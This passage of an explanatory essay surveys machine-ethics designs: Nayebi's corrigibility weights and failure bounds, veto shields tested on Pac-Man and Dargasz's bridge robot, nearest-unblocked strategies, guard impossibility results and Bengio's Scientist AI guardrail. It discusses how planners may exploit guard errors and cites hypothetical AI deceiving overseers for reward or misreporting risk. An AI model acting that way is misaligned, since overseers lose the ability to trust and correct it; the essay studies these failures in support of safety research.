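- U₂, switch access: 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, and negative if that probability changes.
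- U₃, truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution: 0 if the assistant leaves its expectations for a range of other goals unchanged, and as low as −1 if it changes them a lot.
- U₅, usefulness: the ordinary task score, which lies between −B and B.

The assistant maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy three further conditions:

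α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B ÷ |c_min|) α₅

Here c_min is the smallest nonzero side-effect penalty. Each condition compares a gain with the worst loss that could come with it. An assistant that waits instead of acting alone gains 2α₁, because U₁ rises from −1 to +1. At worst it loses 2α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on caution and 2Bα₅ on the task. Dividing both sides of that comparison by 2 gives the first condition. The second condition makes the same kind of comparison for replacing a lie with the truth, and the third for avoiding a mild side effect. The weight on switch access needs no separate condition because an assistant that waits leaves the switch alone.

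Nayebi's remedy still adds its scores into a single number. Unlike an ordinary reward, this sum includes deference, honesty and caution, weighted heavily enough to outrank the task. The games Nayebi analyses also contain no action that overwrites these scores. The impossibility result is therefore a good argument against relying on a task reward alone, but it does not show that the scores have to remain separate. The practical reason to separate them is that engineers can test each one by itself.

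### The failure bound

Real scores and planners are imperfect, so Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure. Failure means that the assistant does not wait, lies, or causes an avoidable side effect. The bound depends on three margins:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅

P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × ε

where ε is the planner's error plus four times the model error. Planner error is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one. Model error is the largest gap between the learned total and the true total.

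If B = 1, c_min = −0.5 and the weights are 11, 8, 6, 5 and 1, all three conditions hold because 11 exceeds 9.5, 6 exceeds 3.5 and 5 exceeds 4. The margins are 3, 5 and 0.5, so the failure probability is at most (1/3 + 1/5 + 2) × ε, or about 2.53ε. If both errors are 0.01, ε is 0.05 and the bound is about 12.7%. Most of the bound comes from the small margin on caution. Multiplying the first four weights by ten would reduce the bound to about 0.4% if the errors stayed the same.

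They probably would not, because the model error applies to the weighted total, and larger weights magnify the error in each score. Even with the original weights, an error of 0.01 in every score could add up to 0.31 in the total. The bound would then be more than 300%, so it would guarantee nothing.

The model error must also be small for every possible history of the game, including histories that never came up in training. In the paper's abstract, Nayebi describes scores learned to a small mean-squared error, but this is an average, so it can be small even when the scores are badly wrong in a few rare situations. A planner that searches for high totals may find those situations, and the same problem arises with training signals. No finite amount of ordinary testing can establish the maximum error over all histories, though Nayebi regards the remaining work as the standard machine-learning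 task of collecting enough data and testing the scores.

These figures all apply to a single decision. Nayebi extends the bound to many steps, but only if the margins exceed a term that grows with the discount factor. According to Nayebi, raising the weights can achieve this only for discount factors below 1/2, or below an even lower limit for some choices of c_min. Agents with higher discount factors would need a cap on their rewards. The weights in the example would require a discount factor below 0.01, so that a reward one step away counted for less than a hundredth of an immediate one. Dargasz trained the bridge robot with a factor of 0.9. The bound also gets looser with every step, so the theorem currently guarantees very little for long tasks.

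Even a perfect version would not be a moral agent in the ordinary sense. Nayebi calls corrigibility an "amoral" target and proves that it does not imply benefit. If a careless overseer approves everything, a fully corrigible assistant will ask before taking a harmful action and then take it. Nayebi can guarantee a benefit only by assuming a vigilant human who refuses whenever refusal is better. Deference can also delay help in emergencies, since a bridge robot with these scores would wait for permission to enter the river while somebody was drowning.

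### Objections to strict priority

Nayebi's weights imitate a strict ranking, and for some duties a strict ranking seems right. A robot sent to buy an object should never steal it, however much money that would save. A strict ranking also seems to suit self-driving cars. In *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024) rank avoiding a collision above keeping to the lane, though they note that nobody knows the exact structure of the full hierarchy.

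Strict priority causes trouble when the higher aim involves risk. Suppose that crossing the bridge has a one-in-a-billion chance of knocking somebody into the river, and staying at the depot has none. If minimising expected harm has strict priority, the robot never leaves the depot. Or it may calculate that patrolling the riverbank would prevent slightly more harm, and do that forever. Either way, the package doesn't affect what the robot does, because the lower aim matters only when two options tie on the higher one, and options that differ in risk almost never tie exactly.

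Praiseworthy actions create a similar problem. The agent in the litter game must collect all the moral reward it can before its journey counts. This works because there is only one piece of litter. In a real city there would always be more, so the agent would never finish its journey.

The usual reply is to ignore differences below some cutoff, such as a risk of one in a million. Nayebi's proof already has such a cutoff, because it assumes a smallest non-zero side-effect penalty, c_min. If penalties could be arbitrarily small, no finite weight would satisfy the third condition. But small risks add up over many decisions, as they did for GRACE's Guard. A planner will also accept risks right up to the cutoff whenever that helps with the task. If a route with a risk of 0.9 in a million is one second faster than a route with no risk, the robot will take the faster route.

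Another reply is to replace strict priority with a moderate weight on the moral score. A one-in-a-billion chance of a collision then barely lowers the robot's total score, so the robot can leave the depot. But a valuable enough delivery can also justify a real injury, which strict priority was meant to rule out. An engineer may not know a suitable weight in advance, but the system can adjust it while running. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that raises the weight after a violation and lowers it after safe actions. On MACHIAVELLI, this greatly reduced ethical violations and preserved the reward. Adjusting the weight after violations makes sense for harms that people can tolerate a few times, but not for a fatal collision.

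A better reply restricts strict priority to duties that the agent can always fulfil completely. Strict priority suits a duty such as not lying, because the agent can always stay silent, but not an open-ended aim such as minimising harm. Most of Nayebi's scores are of the first kind. The assistant can always wait and can always send a true message or none, so the higher scores reach their maximum together and the task score can still affect which action the agent chooses.

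### Is morality one more reward?

All of these designs express morality as a number. In their systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik found that many systems treat ethics as an additional reward alongside profit or efficiency. They advise researchers to treat it as established that this can produce much ethical behaviour, and to concentrate on how the rewards should represent ethics.

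Knoks and Slavkovik take up that question with ideas from metanormative theory, the part of philosophy that studies what moral, prudential and other standards have in common. They think a separate moral reward has a clear advantage over a blended one, because people can use a function that measures only moral good and bad to judge whether a policy is morally better or worse. They contrast this with an experiment in which a Pac-Man agent learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The rewards it inferred mixed points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts, so no part of the system represented a moral standard for judging its play.

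A separate moral function makes moral terms applicable, but it can still score the wrong acts as moral. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early example, "Cake or Death", in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. Its best policy is to ask a companion first, then either bake a cake and receive 1 or kill three people and receive 3, depending on the answer. By the example's own standard, the killing is morally right if the answer is death, and changing the weight on the moral score would not correct that.

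They also doubt that a score can fully replace moral reasons. Moral reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, but a single score can rate an action as good or bad in only one respect. Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that one reward may fail to align an agent when values conflict. Using several moral scores, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do, partly solves this problem, because an engineer can then at least see when a plan does well on honesty but badly on safety.

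Knoks and Slavkovik's main objection to that approach is that it ranks values in the same order everywhere. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but a serious promise may matter more than a person's welfare when breaking it would only spare them a trivial discomfort. A weighted sum handles this better than a strict ranking because it considers how much is at stake on each side, but it also lets a large enough benefit outweigh any promise. GRACE's fixed order of priorities is open to the same objection as a strict ranking.

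Knoks and Slavkovik also object to counting the agent's own task as a moral value called "achievement". Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require only that some value rank above it, so a designer could put achievement second and comfort third. The car would then drive over every bump that saved it time, and its policy would still count as "ethical" by their definition. Knoks and Slavkovik would put the task last, so that the agent chooses the most effective policy among the moral ones. This keeps the task from overriding any moral value, but it also makes the task a tie-breaker, with all the difficulties of strict priority.

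## The moral module as a veto

Knoks and Slavkovik want an agent to choose the most effective option among the moral ones. A veto can produce this result without any moral score. The goal system keeps its own reward and preferences, and a separate component stops it from acting on any preference that would break a norm. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give the main engineering reason for using a veto. Engineers who build a norm into a learned policy must retrain the policy whenever the norm changes, whereas a veto layer can treat the policy as a black box without changing it. However, experiments with the bridge robot suggest that the policy often needs retraining anyway.

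### From the ethical governor to reason-based shields

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed the "ethical governor", the early veto on armed robots mentioned at the start. Programmers had to write its version of the laws of war into the software in advance.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After swallowing a "power pellet", Pac-Man can also eat the ghosts, for 200 points each. A "vegan" version of the game prohibits this, which lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370, so an agent that only maximizes its score has a strong incentive to break the rule. At every step, the normative supervisor removes moves that violate a norm from the list of possible moves. The trained policy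 then picks the best remaining move.

Pac-Man can only move in one of four directions or stop, so the supervisor has to connect "do not eat ghosts" to those five actions. Neufeld and colleagues do this with rules that define when an action counts as eating a ghost. Moving north, for example, counts if the ghost is edible and close enough to end up in the same cell as Pac-Man. Since the supervisor cannot predict where the ghost will go, it also blocks moves that might lead to eating it.

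Sometimes every available move breaks a norm. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil by giving each move a score:

score = norms complied with − norms violated

This method counts violations but ignores how serious they are. If one action meant killing somebody and the only alternative meant trespassing and littering, the killing would score higher because it violates one norm instead of two. Vegan Pac-Man has only one prohibition, so it does not expose this weakness. Neufeld and colleagues also tried a "vegetarian" version, in which Pac-Man may eat one of the two ghosts, and achieved full compliance after adding norms they had identified from the supervisor's log.

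The reason-based shield that Baum and colleagues proposed in 2024 also filters the agent's options. Neufeld and colleagues write the norms before the agent starts, whereas this shield applies default logic to reasons that a moral judge teaches it case by case. Baum and colleagues intended the shield to enforce every duty, including the duty to rescue. Dargasz, who built the first working version, used the shield only for prohibitions and gave rescue its own policy.

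### Filtering before the choice or checking after it

Arkin's governor checks an action after the controller has chosen it, while Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Dargasz calls these methods post-shielding and pre-shielding, respectively. A post-shield that rejects an action has to replace it. It can use a default, such as standing still, or request a ranked list from the agent and use the highest-ranked permissible action.

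If the agent ranks all its options, both methods lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the bridge robot ranks moving down first, moving left second and waiting third, and moving down would push somebody into the river. A pre-shield deletes "down", so the robot chooses "left". A post-shield rejects "down" and goes on to the next option, "left".

Unlike a pre-shield, a post-shield has to use its default when the agent proposes only one action and the shield rejects it. The default can be dangerous too. For example, a car that stopped dead whenever its guard rejected an action would cause accidents on a motorway. But a pre-shield needs a list of options, and nobody can list all the messages that a language model might write. GRACE uses both methods. Its Moral Module restricts the types of action in advance, and its Guard checks the concrete proposal afterwards.

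Designers also have to decide whether the veto should operate during training. Anand and colleagues call a shield that is active during training "pre-shielding" and one added afterwards "post-shielding", but both terms also have another meaning in this literature. In Dargasz's experiments, adding the shield only after training could leave the robot delivering nothing.

### Safety, liveness and the duty to rescue

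Whether a veto can enforce a duty depends partly on whether the duty is a safety property (something bad never happens) or a liveness property (something good eventually happens). "Never push anyone off the bridge" is a safety property, so a veto can enforce it by blocking the push.

A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, so no single step violates it and a veto has nothing to block. Dargasz's example is a duty to rescue people who cannot climb out of the water but are in no danger of drowning. However long the robot has ignored them, it can still go back and fulfill the duty.

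The duty to save someone who is drowning falls in between. Dargasz points out that "nobody ever drowns" is formally a safety property, because a death is definite and irreversible. But the robot can obey the rule against pushing people by not acting, whereas the rule against drowning requires it to intervene, because people would drown even if it were not there. This resembles the distinction in moral philosophy between doing harm and allowing it, though philosophers disagree about whether it matters morally.

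Suppose that a swimmer will drown in six steps and the robot needs four steps to reach the swimmer and pull them out. A veto could leave the robot unrestricted for two steps and then block everything except the next step of the rescue. The veto layer would need to calculate how much time was left, which route to take and whether anyone would get in the way. It would therefore have to contain a rescue planner, which would choose the robot's actions from the third step onwards. If the time of drowning is random, there is no last safe moment to start the rescue, because every delay adds some risk.

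This is why Dargasz's robot has a separate rescue policy, which takes over from the delivery policy as soon as the robot concludes that it must rescue someone. The shield operates only while the delivery policy is in control.

Anand and colleagues extend the shield itself so that, besides blocking forbidden actions, it raises the probability of actions that bring the agent closer to something it is supposed to do eventually. Their method works on policies that assign a probability to each action, such as 70% for going left and 30% for going right. In their example, a robot collects rewards on a grid and must keep returning to certain squares. An adjustable parameter sets how strongly the shield favours actions that lead there. With a low setting, the robot stays close to its highest-reward behaviour and visits the squares less often. A high setting is better if, for example, its battery is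 nearly empty.

This shows that a runtime layer can enforce liveness by steering the agent as well as vetoing its actions. The layer also needs a map of which states can lead to which others, but not the probabilities or the rewards. A guarantee that a rescue will happen eventually is of little use to a drowning person, so a designer would have to choose a high setting for rescues.

### The blocked bridge

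Dargasz tested the robot on a seven-by-seven grid with two shores joined by one or more bridges. The shield uses a neural network that estimates whether each move would push somebody off a bridge, and it blocks any move whose estimate exceeds 0.8. Separate networks learn the delivery and rescue tasks.

In one experiment there are two bridges, and a person stands permanently on the left one. Dargasz first trained the delivery network without the shield. It learned the shortest route, which goes over the left bridge and through the person. Dargasz then switched on the shield and started the robot 1,000 times from the upper left corner. The robot pushed nobody, but it delivered no packages because it kept trying to enter the left bridge and the shield kept stopping it.

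The shield restricted the robot's actions but did not change the values it had learned. Every state near the left bridge still had a high estimated value because those states had led quickly to the goal in training. The bridge on the right was free, but the robot had not learned any reason to use it. When Dargasz retrained the delivery network with the shield active, attempts to enter the left bridge no longer led to a reward, and the robot learned to go right. It then completed all 1,000 deliveries without pushing anyone.

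Dargasz next moved the person to the right bridge. The following table gives the results over 1,000 episodes for each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Deliveries | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Person on the left, shield added after training | 0 | 0 |
| Person on the left, shield active during training | 1,000 | 0 |
| Person moved to the right, nothing retrained | 1,000 | 438 |
| Person moved to the right, only the shield's network retrained | 586 | 0 |
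| Person moved to the right, both networks retrained | 1,000 | 0 |

The 438 pushes are the most worrying result, because the norm and the robot's reasoning were both unchanged. The shield's network had no training examples of a person on the right bridge, so it estimated the risk as low. A hand-written rule such as "never enter a square with a person in it" would have worked on either bridge. The failure therefore counts against learned shields more than against shields in general, but outside a grid world, learned estimates are often the only ones available.

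The other failures would also affect a hand-written shield. An engineer who improves a veto may have to retrain the goal system too, since its old plans may depend on options that the veto has removed. According to Dargasz, Neufeld and colleagues had the same problem. This weakens the claim that designers can update the moral part of a layered agent without changing the rest. A goal system that plans afresh at every step would adapt better if it had information about what the veto would block.

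### The dilemma test

The best-known of these experiments tests the conflict between the two duties. One person crosses the only bridge, while a second walks along the lower shore and falls into the water at a particular spot. Anyone the robot collides with on the bridge always falls in too. People drown after a fixed time, which the robot cannot observe.

An automated moral judge taught the robot both duties and told it to put the rescue first if they conflicted. Dargasz compared this reason-based robot with an agent trained on a weighted sum, using the ethical-embedding method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The agent's moral weight was 3.45, between the calculated minimums of 0.53 for a fixed start and 3.56 for every possible state. Each system then had 1,000 test episodes:

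| Agent | Deliveries | Episodes with someone in the water | Episodes with a rescue | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based | 1,000 | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Weighted sum | 1,000 | 874 | 874 | 0 |

Both agents rescued people in every episode in which anyone needed it. The reason-based robot made fewer rescues, 631 against 874, because it often delivered its package before the walker reached the dangerous spot, and delivery ended the episode.

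The weighted-sum agent had learned where the walker would fall, so it went there first, waited for the accident, pulled the person out and then made its delivery. Its score rewarded rescues but gave it nothing when nobody fell in, so it would have had no incentive to shout a warning even if it could. The reason-based robot acquires a duty only when somebody is in the water, so it doesn't wait or prepare for accidents.

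The 44 pushes have a different explanation. They match the 44 episodes in which the robot's duties conflicted. The shield's network had correctly identified the dangerous moves, but the robot had learned from the judge that rescuing came first, so the rescue policy was in control and the shield did not apply. The robot pushed the person on the bridge into the water and pulled everybody out afterwards. The weighted-sum agent waited one step for the person on the bridge to move. A push would have taken a point off its reward before weighting, whereas a short delay took off almost nothing and still left enough time to reach the swimmer.

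On these figures the weighted-sum agent behaved better. Dargasz replies that it did so only because it had learned the drowning time from this simulation, which is overfitting, or learning accidental features of the training examples. A robot that relied on such a detail in a real river might wait too long. The reason-based robot's priorities came from a judge who did not know the drowning time, so they could not depend on it.

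To test this, Dargasz gave swimmers a 10% chance of drowning at each step and gave each collision a 50% chance of pushing somebody in. Without retraining, the reason-based robot started in the dilemma 1,000 times, pushed somebody in 456 times and completed 761 rescues. With an 11% chance of drowning, it pushed somebody in 458 times and completed 719 rescues. Dargasz counts this steadiness as a form of moral robustness, because such a small change in risk should not suddenly change what the robot does.

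But at a 30% chance of drowning, the robot pushed somebody 450 times and succeeded in only 413 rescues. It still rushed across the bridge in every case, even though most rescues now failed. Dargasz concedes that people may object to the robot's priorities here. Ignoring probabilities keeps the robot from overreacting to small changes in them, but also from reacting to large ones. There was also no weighted-sum agent for comparison, because Dargasz could not apply that training method to a random environment.

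A further experiment suggests that the reason-based agent can overfit too. In a world with two bridges, Dargasz trained both agents with a dangerous spot on the lower shore and then moved the spot to a bridge. The weighted-sum agent made 61 rescues in the 791 episodes in which somebody was in the water, and the reason-based agent made 99 in 396. The reason-based agent missed rescues mostly because its rescue network kept heading for the old spot, even though its reasons carried over to the new layout. It was still easier to repair, because Dargasz only had to replace the rescue network, while the weighted-sum agent needed a new weight and complete retraining.

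The reason-based robot also worked on a larger map of nine by nine squares, with three bridges and four people. It made all 1,000 deliveries and 568 rescues in 577 episodes with somebody in the water. It pushed people 40 times, again exactly as often as its duties conflicted. Dargasz stopped the calculation of the weighted-sum agent's moral weight after two hours, before it had finished.

Dargasz suggests a better set of duties for the dilemma. The robot's only rescue duty was to save people as quickly as possible, so waiting even one step violated it. A designer could add a duty to save people before they drown and rank it first, followed by the duty not to push anyone and then the duty to be quick. The robot would then wait for the bridge to clear whenever it had time. This would probably remove most of the 44 pushes, but the robot would need to estimate how long a swimmer could stay afloat,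 and someone would have to decide how certain that estimate should be.

### Duties the robot learned differently

The robot learned its reasons from the judge, but it learned what fulfilling them involves from reward functions that Dargasz wrote separately. Some of the results differed from what the judge expected.

Under the judge's version of the rule against pushing, the robot must not step onto a bridge while somebody is there, and a robot already on the bridge must stop. But the network was penalised only for pushing people, so the robot learned to walk onto an occupied bridge and halt just short of the person. The judge also requires the robot to help whoever fell in first. The rescue network was rewarded when nobody was left in the water, so it learned to begin with the nearest person. In one case, the robot pushed somebody off the bridge on its way to a rescue and then rescued that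 person first.

In both cases the judge keeps sending corrections, and the robot ignores them because it already has the reasons they contain. Anyone who inspected only its reasoning would find nothing wrong, because they would see that the robot accepts a duty "not to push" but not what its networks treat as pushing. This seriously limits transparency in layered designs. A better reward function could remove the difference between the robot's interpretation and the judge's, but the designer would have to notice it first. Dargasz suggests learning the reward from the judge's feedback, which would bring the two interpretations closer together.

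Dargasz also looked at how much strict duties reduce the robot's usefulness. In one test, a person is stuck in the water but cannot drown. The robot can go straight there, or take a slightly longer path that lets it deliver the package first. It always goes straight there, because the rescue policy takes no account of the delivery. Most people would probably accept the detour. A duty to help eventually would allow the detour, but without a deadline it would also allow the robot to keep putting the rescue off.

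### The nearest unblocked strategy

When a veto blocks an agent's favourite plan, the agent turns to the next best one. Dargasz wanted this at the blocked bridge, since the next best plan was to use the other bridge. But the next best plan can also be almost the same as the blocked one. Suppose a gardener wants a delivery robot to keep off the flowers, but only forbids it to cut across the rose bed. If the path is longer, the robot may cut across the tulips instead.

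Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the general problem through an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that heroin also makes people happy, so its programmers add a penalty for giving people heroin. The AI then considers cocaine, and later a drug that nobody has listed. Each correction seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to think of an option the programmers did not anticipate. A veto has the same weakness as a penalty because both leave the original goal in place.

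According to Arbital, the problem arises under three conditions. The agent searches for whatever best serves its goal, the setting is too rich for anyone to list all the alternatives to a forbidden plan, and the agent lacks a complete account of what people value. If it had such an account, people could simply tell it to avoid everything bad. Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition. If an agent may not play in the centre, a programmer can check all the other squares and confirm that none has the same strategic role. Dargasz's grid is nearly as simple, which is one reason why good results there are weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a city.

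One commenter on the article agrees with the analysis but doubts that it will matter much. The commenter thinks no sensible developer would build a system that maximises an explicit goal subject to a list of exceptions, because such a design would fail for many other reasons. The author replies that advanced agents will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options, however they are built. Today's language-model agents do not have a single written goal, which supports the commenter's view. But developers do train them to complete tasks and then add rules about what they may not do, so part of the problem remains.

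Arbital recommends replacing the list of forbidden plans with a list of approved ones. A robot that may use only marked paths will not damage roses or tulips, but it also cannot cross a lawn to help a child who has fallen into the pond unless somebody has approved that in advance. GRACE's permitted types of action work similarly, but a type such as "report the risk of harm" is broad enough to include actions that nobody would approve of.

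*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows mathematically that some such trade-off is unavoidable. It considers a language model that can produce any finite text and a guard that is a computer program. The guard can block every forbidden text and pass every permissible one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. The "only if" part holds because a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm.

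For some clear policies, no algorithm can decide every case correctly. One example is a policy that forbids any computer program that would run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it would. A guard could still block all such programs by accepting only those with a built-in time limit, but it would then reject infinitely many programs that would eventually stop. The theorem doesn't establish how often a guard will make mistakes in practice, and guards can enforce many policies exactly. But it does mean that better engineering cannot produce, for every policy, a guard that blocks everything forbidden and nothing else.

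### The Scientist AI guardrail

A guard that predicts whether an action will cause harm could block harmful actions that a list of prohibitions leaves out. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail of this kind as part of a design called Scientist AI.

At its centre is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Separate, inspectable code does any planning and asks the Predictor how likely a proposed action is to cause a specified harm. The code compares this probability with the probability of the same harm if the system does nothing. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the action if

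log-odds(harm if it acts) − log-odds(harm if it abstains) > α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose that α is 0.5. If acting raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.70 and the guardrail blocks the action. If acting raises it from 50% to 60%, the difference is only about 0.41 and the action goes ahead, although it adds ten times as much risk. The formula mainly measures how many times larger the odds become. This makes sense for rare catastrophes, where a doubling of the risk is alarming, but it would be a strange way to protect a patient who is already in serious danger.

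Like other vetoes, this guardrail cannot make an agent help anyone. It measures added risk against doing nothing, so inaction always passes, even when someone is drowning. The Predictor supplies the forecast, but people have to decide what counts as harm and where to set α. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that the Predictor will discover moral truths.

The theory is mostly about whether the forecast will be honest. A model trained to imitate people or to please them might report a low risk because that is what people would say or want to hear. A model with goals of its own might do so to help a plan go ahead. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent both. Before training, software converts most texts into records of who said what, such as "author A wrote X". The Predictor then has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether X is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability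 that follows from a fixed set of starting assumptions and the data. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers, so it has no direct incentive to influence events.

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define a Predictor as dangerous if, even behind its own guardrail, its use would raise the risk of a given harm above a set limit. Their main theorem in the July 2026 version states that

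P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, where each group contains all possible Predictors whose answers are equally far from the target. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make them at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

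The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the important question is whether R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that a complicated harm would require the Predictor to underestimate the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way, and that very few possible Predictors would happen to do this. For C, they argue that training would not favour those few, because it never rewards consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a numerical value for R or C. The 2026 results are theorems about a design, and Bengio and colleagues specify only the requirements for the software that converts the texts.

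The theorem also leaves out several failures that a guard is most likely to meet. It concerns harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it does not cover a robot that pushes someone off a bridge after one ordinary misjudgement. It measures safety against what the data imply, so a hazard the data do not reveal can get past even a perfect Predictor. It also does not cover deliberately misleading questions or the safety of agents that other people build around the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues state these limits clearly. Within them, the argument addresses the real worry that a guard clever enough to be useful might have aims of its own.

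### Whether the guard must be as capable as the planner

A guard needs little knowledge to recognise a definite event, such as the robot entering an occupied square, but to enforce a norm about consequences it has to predict them. This doesn't require all the planner's abilities. For example, a guard that watches for poisonous products needs detailed knowledge of chemistry but not of marketing. However, its forecasts of the harms it is responsible for have to be at least as good as the planner's, or the planner may select plans whose dangers the guard underestimates. The 438 pushes at the right bridge show that this can happen even when the planner isn't searching for ways around the guard. The delivery network followed its usual route, and the guard had not learned about the new position.

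Designers have often hoped to avoid the problem by using a weak guard, because they think a weak system is easier to trust. Bengio and colleagues reason instead that if a guard can be highly capable without having goals, it need not be weak, and its forecasts could match those of any planner. They even expect the training that makes the Predictor more accurate to make it safer too. This would be the most satisfactory answer if it worked, but it would be expensive, because the developers of a powerful planner would need to build a second system with comparable knowledge. The theorem also does not cover a planner that searches for the guard's remaining errors.

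A weaker guard can also stay safe by refusing every plan it cannot assess, but this makes the system less useful, and the loss grows with the planner's ability. A planner that invents better treatments or faster routes will produce more plans that the guard cannot judge, and the guard will reject good ones along with bad ones. The system's operators will then be under pressure to loosen the threshold, especially if a competitor's agent is allowed to do more.

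## The moral module as a source of training signals

A moral module that supplies training signals is meant to make the goal system give harmful plans a low value in the first place, so that a guard has fewer of them to block. But the resulting motive comes from a learning algorithm that adjusts the agent to the signals, and it may not be the motive the designer intended.

### From a signal to a motive

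Many reinforcement-learning agents estimate how much reward will follow from each state and correct the estimate after every step. A common rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + η × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the estimate for the current state, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and η is a small learning rate. Suppose the moral module gives the bridge robot −1 for a push, and the robot has so far valued both the square in front of a pedestrian and the square beyond at 0. With η = 0.1, the first collision lowers the estimate for the square in front to −0.1. Further collisions lower it more. Because each estimate depends on the next one, the squares that usually lead to a collision lose value too. Eventually the robot turns away several steps before it could push anyone, and it goes on doing so after the designer removes the module.

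The training signal does not determine what the robot learns to avoid. If the module's camera covers only half the bridge, "never push people" and "never push people in front of the camera" earn the same reward. Which tendency emerges depends on which is easier for the network to learn and on what it has learned before.

Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, imagines somebody secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to come to want people to notice it following the rules, and to deceive them when that works better. Children often respond to praise and punishment differently from this robot. The post *endogenous alignment* attributes this to existing instincts that rewards and punishments can build on. A machine would need some equivalent of these instincts to respond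 as children do.

### Byrnes's steering system

Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has tried to work out what those instincts are. His underlying theory, explained in an essay in Asterisk magazine, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world and makes plans, but it can do little at birth. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a mostly fixed set of rules that evolved long ago. It generates the rewards and other signals that the learning subsystem learns from.

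This arrangement has its own version of the pointers problem. A researcher who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist feels ashamed, but evolution cannot have produced an innate rule about scientists. Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. An innate rule makes a baby laugh when it detects slight danger but is basically safe, as when somebody tickles it. An assessor learns which patterns in the learning subsystem come before a laugh. As the child's concepts become more abstract, the assessor also starts to respond to jokes and awkward moments, which extends the fixed rule to things that did not exist when it evolved.

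Some findings fit the theory. A 2023 study found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types, which makes sense if the most detailed evolved instructions are there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests many specialised training signals instead of one general reward. But Asterisk describes the theory as far from validated in its details.

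An engineer could copy this structure in a machine with a world model, a planner and a fixed reward program. It would resemble LeCun's planner, with the steering subsystem in place of the intrinsic cost and the assessors in place of the critic. The moral module would be the part of the reward program that responds to other people.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests basing the moral module on two human drives. Sympathy Reward is positive when the agent thinks a friend feels pleasure and negative when it thinks the friend feels displeasure. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about the agent. In people, the same circuits can reverse for enemies, which produces spite and enjoyment of fighting. A programmer might prevent this by permanently setting "friend or enemy" to "friend", but leaving out a major human emotion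 could disrupt how the agent simulates others' feelings.

These drives would require the reward program to have access to the agent's own concepts of human feelings. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch a lot of video until it forms these concepts, then having programmers find and label them inside the network. Approval would come from conversations with real people, and image recognition could determine whose approval counts. Nobody yet has the detailed model of human emotions that would make this much easier.

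### What sympathy and approval would do

Sympathy alone would make a dangerous agent. It creates a desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, and a powerful agent would look for the most effective means to that outcome. One way would be to strap everybody to a table on a heroin drip. Another would be to kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

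Sympathy also has to apply to the right beings. People respond to innate cues such as faces and voices, and a machine with badly chosen cues might neglect humans or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes points out that people also sometimes avoid thinking about someone who is suffering because it feels unpleasant. A machine whose reward depends on its thoughts about people's feelings could do the same, since ignoring a victim would end the negative reward just as helping would.

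Approval Reward pushes against this kind of ruthlessness. It makes people want the approval of their friends and idols, and it operates even when they only imagine what those people would think. Over time, people come to take pride in being a certain kind of person. Someone who takes pride in honesty has a motive to tell the truth even when nobody can check, and someone who takes pride in respecting other people's wishes will not put them on a drip against their will.

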